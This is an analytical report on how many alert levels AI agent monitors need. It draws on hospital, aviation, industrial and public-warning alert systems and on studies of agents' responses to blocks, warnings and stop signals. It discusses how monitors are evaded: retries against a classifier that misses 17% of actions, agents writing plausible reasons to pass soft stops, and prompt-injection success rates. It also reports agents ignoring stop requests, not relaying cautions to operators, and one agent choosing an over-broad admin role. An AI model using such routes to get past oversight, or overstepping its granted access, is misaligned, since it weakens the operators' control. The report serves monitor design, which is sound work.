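If too many alerts make doctors ignore the important ones, removing the minor ones should help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 studies, including a randomised trial that tested this idea in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to software that raised alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% interval 5% to 18%).

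This is the strongest evidence here for cutting alerts, but four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the change added alerts in those units. The overall result therefore shows that a short list of serious alerts is better than what the units had before, but not how much of the gain came from removing other alerts.

Hospitals have also tried cutting back alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of bed. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, a randomised trial, found that reducing these alarms on wards that used them heavily was no worse than usual care, within a preset margin. It remained uncertain whether wards could safely remove them altogether.

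The evidence that drug alerts improve patients' health is much weaker than the evidence that they change prescribing. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the studies don't establish whether alerts reduce harm.

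Bell and colleagues were more positive, since 58 of their 69 studies found better prescribing. But 89% of the non-randomised studies found an improvement, compared with only 62% of the randomised trials, which suggests that weaker methods exaggerated the benefit. All four studies of purely passive alerts found an improvement, which seems to contradict the findings on the Shanghai reminders, but none of the four was randomised.

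Tiering itself has been tested less rigorously. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, single-site studies have shown that tiered alerts, mandatory reasons for overriding severe alerts, and machine learning that suppresses unhelpful alerts are feasible.

Hospitals haven't settled on a number of levels either. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which records the views of an expert panel, found no clear consensus in the literature. The US Veterans Administration classified drug interactions as "critical" or "significant", while another proposal had five categories.

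### What carries over to AI monitors

Doctors are trained, accountable for their decisions and familiar with the patient, so it is often reasonable to let them override an alert. A Cowork user who can't read a shell command is much less equipped to make that decision. Yet even with their training and accountability, doctors at the hospital without tiered alerts in Paterno's study overrode two-thirds of the most severe ones. So an operator shouldn't assume that an easily dismissed prompt will be reliable because its users are experts.

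Hospital alerts also follow fixed rules about known drugs, so pharmacists in Shanghai could find and correct the faulty rule for the nasal spray. The closest equivalent in Claude Code is a deny rule that a company writes for a particular command. It is riskier to extend the hospital results to a hard block based on a language model's judgement, because nobody can list in advance the harmless actions the model will stop. Even the Philadelphia block, which covered a single well-understood pair of drugs, stopped treatment that patients needed. An AI operator that uses hard blocks therefore needs to let someone other than the blocked user grant exceptions, and should check what happens to the work the monitor stops.

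Delaying an AI agent's task is usually less dangerous than delaying a patient's treatment. A developer can wait an hour to delete a folder, but a patient with a serious infection may not be able to wait for an antibiotic. Hard blocks are therefore easier to justify for most agent actions, though not when they would interrupt a half-finished database conversion or trade.

The clinicians who worked around hard stops were busy people trying to finish their work. An attacker would try much harder to get past a monitor, and might disguise a harmful action, whereas nobody tries to disguise warfarin as another drug. Soft stops are especially vulnerable. They probably deter doctors partly because entering a reason takes time and effort, but an AI agent can write a plausible reason almost instantly, so a monitor that accepted the agent's reasons would lose that deterrent.

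One member of the expert panel also argued that doctors should accept less risk from a drug combination when an easy alternative exists. By the same reasoning, a monitor can readily block `rm -rf "$VAR"`, because the agent can write out the path and try again. It should allow more risk before blocking an action that has no safer substitute.

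## Alert levels in aviation, industry and public warning

Hospitals usually rank alerts by how much harm could follow. Aircraft designers rank them by how soon the crew has to act, so each level calls for a different response. Process plants follow a similar principle, and the US government's terror alerts show what can happen without it. None of these systems physically stops anyone, so they are a better guide to a monitor's warnings and questions than to its hard blocks.

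### Warning, caution and advisory in the cockpit

US rules for large aircraft divide cockpit alerts into three levels. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), from the Federal Aviation Administration, defines them by urgency:

| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow |
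| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

In aviation, a "warning" is the strongest alert, used for events such as an engine fire, whereas a warning from an AI monitor is one of the mildest responses.

The levels also differ in how hard they are to miss. Guidance from the US transport department (DOT, 2013) requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and recommends a separate tone for each. The FAA wrote in its 2009 proposal to update the rule (govinfo) that a condition the crew doesn't need to know about shouldn't trigger an alert.

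A serious problem doesn't automatically get the highest alert level. In a document from EASA, the European aviation regulator, a team considered what should happen when a pilot loses guidance during an instrument approach. The team agreed that the pilot must know immediately, but found no convincing reason to require a warning, the highest level. The right response depends on factors the alerting system can't determine, such as whether the pilot can see the runway. An AI monitor faces a similar problem when it can tell that a force push is destructive but not whether the user wants it.

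### Two levels for avoiding a collision

TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on most airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach. It has two main levels of alert. A traffic advisory comes about 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory comes about 15 to 35 seconds before it and gives an instruction, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which the crew should start to follow within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

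Despite their names, a resolution advisory fits the FAA's definition of a warning and a traffic advisory fits its definition of a caution.

On July 1, 2002, a DHL cargo plane and a Russian airliner were heading towards each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the TCAS advisories. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015).

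Both instructions to the Russian crew were clear and urgent, but they contradicted each other. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The international rule is now much clearer. OPSGROUP, a network for flight crews and operators, summarises it as requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain, prevents it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises pilots to notify the controller immediately if following the advisory means departing from the controller's instruction.

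An AI agent can also receive conflicting verdicts if several checks cover the same action. Claude Code resolves such conflicts with a fixed order of precedence for hooks.

### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, concluded from radar recordings that pilots often don't fly resolution advisories correctly, even though these alerts are rare, urgent and specific, and go to trained people whose own lives are at risk. FlightGlobal reports from Eurocontrol's analysis that after eight seconds, pilots were correctly following only 38% of first advisories. They weren't following nearly 24%, and were moving in the opposite direction in 33%.

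Pilots did better on some types of advisory that lasted at least 12 seconds, so slow reactions are part of the problem. But pilots correctly followed no more than 30% of instructions to climb or descend, however long the instructions lasted. About half of pilots didn't reach the required vertical speed. Eurocontrol cautioned that its study couldn't directly determine whether these errors made flying less safe.

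Pilots report better compliance than radar data indicate. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA NOT FOLLOWED* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of resolution advisories and doing the opposite in 6% of cases. Some pilots may not have realised they responded incorrectly, and radar may have misclassified some manoeuvres.

The most common reason for not following a resolution advisory, at 45%, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. This suggests a problem with having two levels. The traffic advisory prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft, and seeing it may persuade them to ignore the resolution advisory. The survey didn't test this explanation. A pilot who sees the right aircraft may sometimes be correct to ignore the advisory, but pilots can also spot the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path. An AI monitor could create the same problem if a mild warning led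 a user to look briefly at a task, decide it was safe and then dismiss a stronger alert.

Some advisories may also be unnecessary. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined 36,689 resolution advisories from five busy US areas, partly because aviation organisations worried that TCAS was reacting to aircraft that controllers had safely separated. Pilots might take other alerts more seriously if there were fewer of this kind.

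Training could also help. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots whose simulator sessions include unannounced advisories tend to react better in real flights. This supports the unannounced tests of human reviewers suggested earlier. Another approach is to rely less on the pilot's reaction. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of resolution advisories in crowded airspace and another that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow them. The second function keeps the alert level but changes who or what carries out the response.

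### Priorities in process plants

Operators of refineries and chemical plants may be responsible for thousands of possible alarms. The main alarm standards are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Many plants also use the guide EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). IEC 62682 sets requirements, whereas EEMUA 191 gives only guidance (IChemE presentation, 2021).

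Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes the ISA-18.2 definition of an alarm, which covers only conditions "requiring a timely response". If the operator has nothing to do, the event shouldn't be an alarm, although the control system can still record it. Engineers apply this rule in a process called rationalisation, in which they review each possible alarm, decide whether it is justified, and record its cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the response. They also assign each alarm a priority, usually one of three or four.

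Emerson, which makes control systems, lists targets for the alarms operators actually receive, along with limits that should trigger corrective action. One target is fewer than 12 alarms per operator per hour. At that ceiling, a 12-hour shift would bring up to 144:

| Priority | Target share | Action needed if the share is | Alarms in a 12-hour shift |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| High | About 5% | Above 15% | 7 |
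| Medium | About 15% | Above 25% | 22 |
| Low | About 80% | Below 50% | 115 |

The high-priority level is useful only if it is rarely used. *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, from the safety consultancy exida, makes the same point about priorities in general, that their value depends on how many alarms get each one. Plants often overuse the top level. In a thesis on industrial alarm data, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard's limit. If that limit was 5%, high-priority alarms made up 25% to 30% of the total. In the example shift, an operator would receive one about every 17 to 20 minutes instead of every 100 minutes.

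An AI monitor's operator could easily make the same mistake, since nobody wants to have rated a dangerous action "low". A limit on the share of actions at each level would reveal this drift, but not which actions were at the wrong level.

The alarm-rate target is also useful for checking whether an ask level sends reviewers too many questions. At 12 questions an hour, one reviewer would need about nine hours for the 109 alarms in the earlier example, and 60 hours for the 720 manual approvals in OpenAI's snapshot. A plant operator's response may involve far more work than reading a prompt, so a reviewer of agent actions might manage a higher rate. But the targets are engineering guidelines, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that people will respond correctly.

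### From five colours to two levels, and then a bulletin

The US government introduced a five-colour terror alert scale in March 2002. It ran from green (low risk) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level never fell to green or blue, so in practice the scale had three levels. The government used red only once, for flights from Britain in 2006.

When the colour changed, people knew that the risk had risen, but often not what to do about it. OODA Loop reported complaints from local officials that the information was too vague and left the police "scrambling" to work out which security measures to take. Schneier (2009) argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that an alert is ineffective if it creates vague dread without giving people anything to do.

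In 2009, a task force recommended cutting the scale to three levels. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) notes that the task force also identified two main audiences, the public and institutions. A single colour had to serve both, even though an airport can add security checks and a commuter can do little. The task force wrote, in text reproduced by Security Debrief, that people were at best indifferent to the system and at worst had a disturbing lack of confidence in it. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

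The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further and replaced the scale in 2011 with two kinds of alert. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* defines them:

- **Elevated:** a credible threat, but with only general information about when and where an attack might happen.
- **Imminent:** a credible, specific and impending threat, or an attack in progress.

An alert could also include the region or type of transport at risk and steps for people to take. This addressed much of the criticism of the colours, which gave the public only a general level of danger.

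But by December 2015, DHS had never issued either kind of alert, even during the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. DHS said no threat had met the criteria. Security Today's *U.S. Revamps Homeland Security Alert System* (2015) reported that the department also thought two categories gave it too little flexibility. These explanations are compatible because DHS had set both thresholds so high that it had no formal way to tell the public about a lesser or more general threat.

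DHS therefore added a third type of notice, the bulletin, for broader trends and for situations that might justify extra precautions but not an alert. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), for example, warned in June of a heightened threat from the conflict with Iran and was set to expire three months later. An expiry date prevents a temporary warning from becoming permanent, as the yellow level effectively did.

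The bulletin made the system more usable but left unclear when DHS should use it. HSToday's opinion piece *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticised DHS for not issuing a notice by the second day of new US and Israeli strikes on Iran, although similar strikes had led to the 2025 bulletin. Choosing the right number of levels doesn't help much if the public can't tell what the absence of an alert means.

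This history supports a middle level for uncertain threats, but nobody measured whether the public took better precautions under one system than another. DHS also issued no alerts in the first four years, so that period provides no evidence about whether people would have responded differently to "elevated" and "imminent".

### Experiments with two, three and four alarm states

These cases suggest that each level should call for a different action by a known person. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by comparing ordinary two-state alarms with "likelihood alarms", whose extra states show how likely a problem is. In these experiments, a "warning" usually means a problem is possible and an "alarm" means it is likely.

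Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 and tested a four-state version on only four people, who also had to do a tracking task. According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, the extra states didn't improve tracking but did help people respond to alerts when the tracking was difficult. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found a similar benefit under heavy workload, with people who had likelihood alarms responding to more of the true alarms and fewer of the false ones.

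Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey tested a three-state system in 2014 with 60 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, 30% of which were faulty. The two-state and three-state versions of the system each flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of those flags were correct. The two-state version showed the same alarm for all 68, while the three-state version showed 16 alarms, 88% of them correct, and 52 warnings, 29% of them correct.

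When participants had no way to check a container, those with the two-state system acted on about 70% of alarms. Those with the three-state system acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and made fewer mistakes overall. They still ignored some alerts, but the extra state led them to ignore the ones that were more likely to be false.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) then tested alarm systems with two, three and four states on 44 students. The four-state system split the warnings into "probably" and "potentially" faulty. The last two columns below are estimates that assume participants chose at random among alerts of the same kind.

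| System | Flags acted on, of 68 | Faulty containers repaired, of 30 | Needless repairs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Two states | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Three states | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Four states | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Participants made significantly fewer mistakes with each extra state, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed didn't differ significantly between systems. For an AI monitor, that would mean fewer interruptions to work but no clear reduction in harm.

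The students with four states also acted on only one of the 34 weakest warnings. They treated these much like an all-clear, but acted on all of the alarms and two-thirds of the stronger warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people had mentally reduced the four states to two, and that a two-state alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well.

A follow-up, *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding a two-state system that raised an alarm only for the top two of the four states, so that 69% of its alarms were correct. This system gave no alarm for six or seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the usual two-state system. Yet its users missed the fewest faulty containers overall, because they acted on every alarm. People distinguished faulty containers from good ones better with the four-state system than with the usual two-state system,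 but the three-state system had no significant advantage.

This result strongly supports the two-level position and agrees with the earlier cost model, in which a better threshold could provide much of the benefit of an extra level. But two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to AI agents. First, participants lost the same two points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, whereas failing to catch an agent deleting a home directory does far more harm than asking an unnecessary question. Second, 30% of containers were faulty. Harmful agent actions are much rarer, so people might not act on every alarm even from a cautious monitor.

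In other experiments, extra alert states didn't help or made performance worse. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would come within three miles. A third, middle alert state marked the hardest cases to judge. It didn't generally help pilots detect conflicts. With it, their tracking was about 7% worse in the first experiment, and their detection was worse in the second when the tracking was difficult. The middle alert was little help in deciding how to respond, because about half of the aircraft it marked in both experiments were real conflicts.

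*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which 18 graduate students searched images of bags for forbidden items, with help from a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The system used either two messages or four, with the extra two expressing less certainty. The number of messages made no significant difference at 70% or 80%. At 90%, people did worse with four messages than with two, and worse than the system would have done alone. Some participants may have second-guessed correct advice because it sounded unsure. The result needs replicating, because there were only six people at each reliability level, and the two less certain messages should have appeared on only about 16 of every 100 images at 90%.

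How the system presents its confidence may matter more than the number of levels it uses. Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2025), in *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty*, let people choose when to consult an aid. When the aid's advice appeared separately from the material they were judging, people consulted graded advice less often than yes-or-no advice and performed worse with it. They did best when the display combined graded advice with the material. A prompt about a file transfer should therefore probably show the monitor's uncertainty next to the relevant detail, such as the origin of the data, instead of adding a label like "medium risk".

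### A level with its own action

Half of the participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiment could also click "check" to see an image that showed whether the container was faulty. This comes closest to directly testing whether an alert level works better when it has its own action.

Users of the two-state system checked 92% of alarms. Users of the three-state system checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and repaired the rest without checking. They treated a warning, the middle level, as a prompt to check, and checked mainly where it was needed. This saved them time, and they completed more of their other work than the two-state users. Both groups made about equally few mistakes, so the middle level didn't improve accuracy, even though checks were quick and removed all doubt. Checking an agent's action usually takes more effort and gives less certainty.

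A level can help even without a separate action. In the same experiment, three states reduced mistakes even when participants could only repair a container or leave it. But the advantage over two states wasn't significant in the later study, and people with four states largely ignored the extra distinction. A separate action also doesn't guarantee that a level will help, as the pilots' responses to resolution advisories show.

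The action can also be automatic. The checks and revisions described earlier work without anyone noticing the alert, so the requirement for a known person matters most for warnings and questions.

Before adding a level, an operator can apply the plant engineers' method by writing down who or what will respond, what the response is, how soon it must happen and what the consequence is if it doesn't.

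## How AI agents respond to blocks and warnings

Many of a monitor's responses go to the agent rather than to a person. After a block, the agent can look for another route, ask the user or give up. After a warning, it may overlook the message or acknowledge it and carry on unchanged, whereas people learn to click past warning prompts.

### What the agent receives

Suppose an agent in an online shop proposes to exchange an item before the customer has agreed. If the monitor denies the call without a reason, the agent learns only that the call didn't run, which could equally mean that the tool is broken. If the monitor gives a reason, the agent also learns which rule applies and perhaps how to satisfy it, in this case by asking the customer to confirm. A warning adds text to what the agent reads and lets it continue. Termination ends the run, so the agent can't correct anything.

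Claude Code uses warnings as well as denials. Anthropic describes a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool outputs for planted instructions. If something looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning to the agent to distrust the content and return to the user's request. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests covered these warnings and the classifier together, so they don't isolate the warnings' effect.

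OpenAI's Codex also treats a failed check differently from a denial. If the reviewer times out, the agent receives a message that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

### Signals that agents can ignore

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested notices that a server shows to an AI agent as it connects. Each notice told agents to leave, asked them to slow down, or only advised caution. Four of the five models reliably registered the notices. When told to leave, those four left in 66 of 80 trials, with rates from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No agent left in response to the milder notices, so the agents distinguished between levels.

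The milder notices had no measurable effect. Agents asked to slow down sent about as many commands as agents that saw no notice, although the task was so short that there was little to slow down. In 100 trials, no agent passed the caution on to its operator, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on the agent to alert the user.

Asking an agent to stop partway through a task was also unreliable. Across six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28. When the software running the agent ended the run as soon as the stop signal appeared, all 120 trials necessarily stopped.

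Most of those models are now old, but newer models don't always respond better. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports tests of a search tool that refused, with an explanation, when a question had no answer in its documents. With these refusals, three smaller models declined to answer 83.7% of such questions, up from 24.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, raising the figure to 17.3%. Models may treat safety warnings more seriously than failed searches, but an operator shouldn't assume so. It is safer to enforce a slowdown or a stop in software, and to send warnings meant for the user directly to the user.

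### What a reason adds to a denial

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared bare denials with denials that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Five fairly small Qwen models worked through 278 simulated customer service tasks under each condition.

| Measure | No monitor | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
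| Denied actions later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

After a bare denial, agents often repeated the same call. Adding hints to denials reduced this and significantly raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, from 5.5% to 9.1%. The evidence that hints help agents complete more tasks is weaker. Compared with no monitor, bare denials significantly reduced task completion and denials with hints did not reduce it significantly, but the two-point difference between the two could be due to chance.

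The 9.1% recovery rate is low partly because it counts only agents that met the missing requirement and then carried out the same action. The policy prohibited some of the denied actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, so the right recovery in those cases was to do something else.

Hints also can't help when there is no permitted way to do the task. In another set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Even with hints, the agents completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1% without a monitor. In the telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

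A monitor could go further and propose a corrected call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that had been denied because of wrong values, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. Their software found a permitted version of 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the test doesn't show whether receiving them would have helped.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector either to end the run or to give the agent feedback before a suspicious call ran. With GPT-4o as the agent, both methods cut successful prompt injections on one benchmark from 56% to about 1%. But the agent completed 27% of users' tasks with no monitor, 21% when the monitor ended runs, and 43% with feedback. Feedback did better than no monitor because it steered the agent from the injected instructions back to the user's task.

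The size of this advantage is uncertain. The version that ended runs also had an extra input filter, which may have stopped some harmless tasks. On another benchmark, the difference in completed tasks was only about two percentage points. Feedback was slightly less protective against malicious users, with the agent refusing 94% of harmful requests instead of 97%.

The content of the feedback mattered more. In a test with another model, prompt injections succeeded 86.5% of the time without a monitor and 26% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating. They succeeded 7% of the time when the agent also received the detector's analysis, including whether the call seemed connected to an attack.

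Feedback can also make an agent's work worse. *ContextCov* (2026) reports an experiment with coding agents that had to follow rules from their projects' instruction files. When automatic checks reported exact violations, 88.3% of the agents' final changes broke no rules, compared with 67.0% without feedback. When a language model criticised the work instead, this fell to 50.3%, and agents often used up all five rounds without fixing the fault. The comparison probably favours the automatic checks, since they seem to have both given the feedback and judged the result. Still, agents that received the critiques also solved the fewest coding problems. This is a reason for caution about Claude Code and Codex, whose denials often include reasons written by a language model.

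### Blocking with a warning or ending the run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared three ways of enforcing a procedure. Seven models each completed 360 runs in each setting, on tasks from 12 templates at five levels of difficulty. In one template, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results with a third. The rules specified, among other things, which tools to call, in what order and how many times.

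In the first setting, the monitor enforced nothing. In the second, it blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, the monitor blocked such calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The compliance score is the share of rules that a run satisfied, with more weight on rules about the order and number of calls.

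| Model | Compliance: none / warning / ending | Correct answers: none / warning / ending |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% / 71.7% / 62.3% | 32.5% / 30.0% / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% / 96.1% / 87.7% | 50.8% / 91.1% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% / 82.9% / 79.9% | 43.3% / 40.3% / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% / 86.7% / 53.0% | 55.6% / 78.6% / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% / 89.6% / 93.7% | 98.9% / 84.2% / 91.1% |
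| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% / 82.3% / 73.9% | 94.4% / 71.1% / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% / 89.1% / 72.4% | 82.8% / 76.7% / 59.7% |

Blocking with a warning raised compliance in five of the seven models and slightly lowered it in the other two, which had the highest compliance without enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez say ending the run was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their tables it ranks last for three models on compliance and for five on correct answers. An agent can't recover from its mistake once its run has ended, and the losses were large. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.6% of answers right with warnings and 32.5% when the monitor ended runs.

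Warnings also reduced the share of correct answers for five of the seven models. The average still rose by about two percentage points because the other two improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct answers fell from 94.4% to 71.1%. Without enforcement, it usually reached the right answer by doing the steps in the wrong order. With warnings, it followed the correct order far more often but made more mistakes.

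Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the rule protects. If an agent must check for dangerous drug interactions before recommending a treatment, a right answer without the check isn't good enough. If the required order is only a convention, the block has interrupted work that would have succeeded. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that blocking unsafe actions one at a time doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which a block raised task success by preventing an action that would have silently corrupted data the agent needed later.

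Agents rarely repeated a blocked call. In the warning setting, they immediately made the same call again after only 2.4% of the roughly 135,000 violations the monitor recorded. That figure excludes cases where an agent changed one detail and broke the same rule again, so an agent could keep breaking rules without raising it. Gemma-4-26B alone was responsible for most of the violations.

The tasks used harmless arithmetic tools and tested whether agents followed a procedure, not whether they would give up a harmful aim. Even a 2.4% rate would be too high for a rule protecting a production database, because about one in 42 blocked calls would go through on the second try. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks a repeated call again instead of letting it through automatically.

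### Denial with continuation

When Claude Code and Codex block an action, they let the agent keep working. Claude Code returns the denial as the result of the tool call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and respect the boundary in good faith. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it to either continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

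In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A narrower role could still achieve the user's goal, so there was no need to end the session.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. The rate in Sankar and colleagues' customer service tests was far lower, at 9.1%, but they counted only the original action, properly carried out, while the Codex figure includes any acceptable way forward.

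Letting the agent continue after a denial matters because false positives add up over a long session, and ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include a denial, justified or not. Anthropic says that when the agent can continue, a false positive requires "a single retry".

That is the best case, since some agents will still need help. In the earlier worked example, a mistaken block wasted five minutes. Suppose the agent's retry takes half a minute, and three in seven mistaken blocks also take up five minutes of a person's time. Three of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot ended with a question to the user. The average time lost per mistaken block then falls to about 2.6 minutes, so the monitor should block actions with more than about a 2.6% chance of being harmful, down from 4.8%. Asking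 a person instead would be worthwhile only if they caught at least 19% of harmful actions, up from 10.5%.

Seven denials are too few for a reliable recovery rate, and OpenAI doesn't say how many were mistaken. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it strengthens the case for two levels. A denial with a reason also achieves much of what the "revise" response in NEXUS does, without requiring the monitor to predict which flagged actions the agent can fix.

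### When repeated denials should stop the agent

An agent may also try to get round a refusal. Even when it doesn't intend to, each retry gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. If every attempt at the same harmful result had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. Real attempts are less independent, because a classifier that blocks one version will probably block a similar one. The risk still grows with each attempt, so repeated denials should eventually lead to a stop.

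Both products set two limits:

| Product | Denials in a row | Total denials | What happens at the limit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session | A person takes over approvals |
| Codex | 3 | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn | Codex interrupts the turn |

A turn is the work Codex does in response to one message from the user. Any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. The limit on total denials applies even when denials are scattered among approved actions.

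None of the tasks in *AgentLTL* involved a harmful aim, so its results show the downsides that stopping an agent can have but not the benefits. The results also suggest that a limit of three suits some models better than others. Qwen3.5-397B followed the rules more closely when the monitor ended runs than when it only warned, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse.

Handing control to a person keeps most of the protection of stopping the agent and loses less work, since the person can let a harmless agent continue. This is also a better time to ask than at an ordinary approval prompt, because several denials have already shown that something may be wrong. When Claude Code runs from a script with nobody present, it ends the process instead. That could leave a job such as a database conversion half finished, so the operator of an unattended agent should make sure someone can restore the system.
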